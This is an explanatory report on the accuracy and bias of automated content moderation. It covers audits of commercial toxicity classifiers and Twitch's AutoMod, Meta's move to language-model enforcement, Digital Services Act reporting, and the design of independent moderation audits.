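Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five services that websites can use to screen text. Each service returns scores for categories such as hate or insult, and none is a chat model. Most of the suppliers don't disclose what kind of model produces the scores.

The researchers used four public datasets, two of which show the main pattern. The abuse in Civil Comments, an archive of news comments, is mostly explicit, while the hate in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written sentences, is mostly implicit. About half the texts in each were toxic or hateful. The researchers kept only texts on which all the annotators agreed, so these should have been fairly easy cases.

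| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% (probably about 54%) |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

All five missed more hate when it was implicit. OpenAI's published miss rate on ToxiGen, 33.2%, doesn't fit its published accuracy of 70.3%, which implies a miss rate of about 54%.

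Part of the problem is where the services set their thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more. Amazon's results on Civil Comments are the best in the table, but at Bluesky's base rate only a quarter of its flags would be correct.

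Hartmann and colleagues tested what the services react to by replacing words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. The minority version usually scored higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference averaged 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Words for Latin Americans often scored lower than the word for white people, so the bias doesn't affect every minority. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

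The likely cause is training data in which these words appear mostly in hate speech. In HateXplain, one of the four datasets, annotators labeled 85% of the sentences containing neutral minority terms as hate speech. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless sentences.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses. Neutral sentences that named a group made up between 6% and 27% of the wrong flags, depending on the service, and counterspeech made up 6% to 9%. Implicit hate made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the misses. In up to 13% of these supposed errors, the two researchers thought the service was right and the dataset's label was wrong.

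These tests ran from March to August 2024, and suppliers have since changed or withdrawn some of the services. They also covered the products only in isolation. A website that buys one chooses its own thresholds and may have people check the flags, so the error rates can't show how many posts any site wrongly removed.

### Test messages on Twitch

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a filter in live use on the video streaming site Twitch. AutoMod is an older kind of machine-learning classifier that Twitch offers to people who run channels. It holds suspicious chat messages for a moderator to review.

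Shukla and colleagues surveyed 43 large platforms and found only two, Reddit and Twitch, where they could post hateful text without exposing users to it and also configure the moderation tools. On Twitch, they set up channels that nobody else watched and ran three bots. One posted messages, another recorded what a viewer would see, and the third received a notice, with the reason, whenever Twitch's AutoMod tool blocked a message. They sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts.

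Some messages never reached either recording bot. Most of these contained certain slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that a separate blocklist removed them before they reached AutoMod.

With the relevant filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. In a collection of real social media posts, it caught only 19% of those that every annotator had called offensive. On two collections of implicit hate, it caught 6% to 7%. When the researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had passed and replaced the name of the group with a slur, it blocked all of them.

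Twitch's guidelines permit sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear. To test whether Twitch's AutoMod follows this rule, Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences around them. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. In one example, it held the message "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through one that called for separate classes for trans students because the writer found them disgusting.

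The 98.5% figure shows that AutoMod wasn't applying the exception in Twitch's own policy. It is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary chat, because the researchers picked the phrases for their sensitivity and a language model wrote the sentences. A moderator can release a held message, but in a fast-moving chat the conversation may be over by then.

AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether they arrived alone or among harmless ones, so it classified each message without using the conversation around it.

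Shukla and colleagues gave seven open language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to classify the same kind of messages. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful ones, while AutoMod caught 24% in this comparison. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, and AutoMod's was 0.34. Even a model with 2 billion parameters did far better than AutoMod. But the models ran outside Twitch, without the delays and volume of a live chat, and the datasets were public, so the models may have seen them in training. The comparison is good evidence that a chat model with a written policy could replace a weak filter. It doesn't show that the model would handle the supportive messages well, because that part of the audit tested only AutoMod.

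### Meta's move to language models

The largest known deployment is at Meta. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy its experimental AI enforcement systems wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

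Meta said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. It didn't publish the systems' accuracy in any language. It said people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

In June, the Financial Times reported a much faster schedule. According to The News International's summary of that report, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), Meta wanted language models to take over more than 90% of review work for some formats by the end of the year. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员* (2026), attributes the plan to four unnamed people, who said that language models had already replaced about half of the requests for human review that year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, attributes the 50%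 figure to Meta itself. Hutchinson's headline refers to staff, but replacing 90% of review work would not necessarily replace 90% of staff, because the remaining cases may take people much longer.

The new system is based on a large language model, but it may not be an ordinary chat model. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta had switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. If so, the current system is more like a guard classifier trained for a single platform, and it could have learned Meta's past decisions, including the mistakes, along with its written rules.

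By November, some employees were describing serious problems to the Guardian, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Users found it harder than before to get these mistakes corrected. Some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and one employee who tried to contact colleagues about a problem found that their teams no longer existed.

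Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when acting against violating content and found 10% more violations.

The employees could see cases and internal failures that outsiders can't, but a few accounts can't establish how often such failures happen. The employees who spoke may also have been the unhappiest. The Association for Progressive Communications reports in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that Meta had announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including some in the teams that work on platform safety. Meta's figures come from systematic tests, but Meta designed the tests and chose which results to release.

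### What Meta's averages leave out

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose that human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts and the AI system makes 870 on the same set:

| Language of the posts | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 900 | 670 |
| Other languages | 100 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 870 |

In this invented case, the system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the less common languages. An employee who handles complaints in one of those languages would see moderation get much worse.

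The average could hide similar differences between policies. Meta's March figures showed 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation, while its November figures showed 13% fewer overall. If the tests were comparable, mistakes under the other policies must have fallen by less than 13% on average, and under some of them they may have risen. A larger improvement on solicitation wouldn't be surprising, because solicitation posts often follow a template, while hate speech and harassment depend more on context.

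Relative figures also give no error rate. Finding 10% more violations could mean going from 50% to 55% of them, or from 80% to 88%. Meta doesn't define a mistake either. If it counts only wrongful removals, a system could make fewer mistakes while leaving up more abuse in some categories. And if the tests used posts already waiting for review, they left out any violations nobody had flagged.

Meta also did not say how many of the new system's decisions users appealed, or how many of those it reversed. These figures would help test the employees' claim about appeals, but they would need careful interpretation, as do similar figures under European law.

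### Disclosures under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that restrict a post to tell the user why, and whether they used automation. All but the smallest platforms also send these explanations to a public database run by the European Commission. The database records whether a platform used automation to find a post and to decide on it, but not whether the system was a chat model, a guard classifier or something older.

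Platforms must also publish regular reports on their moderation, with the number of complaints, the number of decisions they reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, the kind of detail that Meta's 13% figure lacks. This requirement doesn't cover Arabic, Turkish or Hindi, which are not official EU languages.

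The Act doesn't define the error rate. A platform could base it on successful appeals, which would make its system look much better than it is. Suppose that an automated system removes a million posts. Users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15,000:

reversals as a share of appeals = 15,000 ÷ 50,000 = 30%

reversals as a share of removals = 15,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.5%

The 30% figure probably overstates the error rate, because people who think they were wronged are more likely to appeal. The 1.5% figure is accurate only if every removal without an appeal was correct. If 10% of those 950,000 removals were wrong, the true error rate would be 11%.

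The second figure also falls when appealing gets harder. If only 10,000 users had managed to appeal and 3,000 had won, reversals would have fallen to 0.3% of removals with the same classifier. Meta's employees described users having difficulty appealing, so a low reversal count from Meta would be poor evidence that its systems rarely err.

Under the Act, people who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so complaints can reveal some missed violations, but not those that nobody reported. The Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions by automated means alone. This gives European users some protection against the same model repeating its mistake on appeal.

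### What outside groups are asking for

In October 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into language models in moderation. It is drawing on early, confidential access to Meta's deployment, which is closer access than other outsiders have. It has asked the public how language models compare with existing classifiers and reviewers, which posts should go to human reviewers, how well the models work in languages with little training data, and how to test and audit them.

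The Board is willing to run its own tests, as it did with political speech in July. But Meta funds the Board, as Constantin (2026) points out in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, and nobody else can check what the Board learns under a confidentiality agreement. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* by calling for regular audits of actual performance. They also urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

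The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is firmer about keeping humans involved. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, July 2026) sets out its recommendations for companies and lawmakers. EFF wants automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and wants users to be able to add context to their appeals. It also asks for regular audits for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. EFF cites a principle that companies should automate moderation only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy. The principle sets no numerical threshold, and a platform could hardly show that it meets the standard without publishing error rates.

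EFF also accepts the main argument for automation, that it can spare poorly paid human moderators from viewing horrific material. In some categories, such as graphic violence, this benefit might justify an error rate somewhat above that of human reviewers, if appeals work well.

CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, is more concerned about hate that platforms miss. Its October comment to the Board (CyberWell, 2026) describes an Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice box emoji to stand for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also asks whether language models can enforce rules in usernames, comments and audio, and whether platforms treat accounts with large followings as strictly as small ones.

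Meta's moderation had already missed abuse expressed in emoji. In February, the Board overturned Meta's decisions in two cases in which users had aimed monkey emojis at Black people (CyberWell, 2026). The Board told Meta to audit its training data for such uses across languages and to send these posts to reviewers who know the language and region. Two cases are too few to show how often Meta misses emoji abuse, but they are a reason for audits to measure it separately.

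### What a sufficient audit would contain

An audit that could settle these disputes would start with a random sample of all posts, including those that nobody flagged or reported. Outsiders can rarely draw such a sample, but Bluesky's posts are public, so researchers could estimate the violations it missed. On most platforms, the company would have to supply the sample or let auditors draw it.

Since violations are rare, it is cheaper to sample flagged and unflagged posts separately and then scale up the results. Suppose that a system flags 20,000 of a million posts:

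| Posts | Total | Sample that people label | Violations in the sample | Estimated violations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 9,800 |

The precision is 70%, and the second row makes it possible to estimate recall:

recall = 14,000 ÷ (14,000 + 9,800) ≈ 59%

Because the unflagged sample contained only 50 violations, the true recall could plausibly be between about 52% and 66%. An audit that checked only the flagged posts would miss the 9,800 violations.

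The people who label the sample should not know what the system decided or whether the post is still up, because the system's verdict could sway them. They need the written policy, including any internal guidance on exceptions, and the surrounding thread. At least two people should label each post independently, and someone responsible for the policy should settle disagreements. In a case about a speech in Pakistan's parliament, Meta's automated systems flagged a video 45 times, and two human reviewers then reached opposite verdicts on it. The audit should report how often labelers disagree and keep a separate category for posts that a reasonable person could label either way.

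To support a claim such as "13% fewer mistakes than humans", the auditors would also have to give the same posts to the platform's ordinary reviewers under normal working conditions. They would then check both sets of decisions against the blind labels.

**Results by language and group** need much larger samples. To estimate recall to within about 5 percentage points, auditors need around 340 violations. At Bluesky's base rate, they would have to draw a simple random sample of some 12,600 posts to get that many, and repeat this for every language. Oversampling posts that resemble violations would reduce the work, as long as the auditors adjusted for it afterwards. They should also separate the results by policy and by the group that a post mentions. CyberWell's concerns suggest separating them by where on the platform the text appears and by account size as well. For small groups, auditors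 could repeat the word-replacement test by Hartmann and colleagues.

The audit should report how many users appealed, how long they waited, whether a person decided the appeals and how often the platform reversed its removals. The auditors should also label a random sample of removals that nobody appealed, to replace the assumption behind the 1.5% in the earlier example with a measurement. Comparing this sample with the appeals would show whether speakers of some languages lose posts wrongly but rarely appeal.

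The platform would also need to record which component made each decision, along with the model version, policy text and threshold in force at the time. Otherwise auditors can't tell a chat model's error from a blocklist's, as the vanished messages on Twitch illustrate. The records should include posts on which the model gave no verdict. Auditors would have to repeat the measurements after a major change to the model or the policy.

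Someone other than the platform has to control these audits. Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should mandate audits of moderation algorithms based on the principles of independence, access, publicity and resources. The Oversight Board's arrangement with Meta offers access but little publicity, while the Twitch audit was independent and public but had only the access of an ordinary account. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. Such a request may be the most realistic way to obtain a random sample of posts in the EU.
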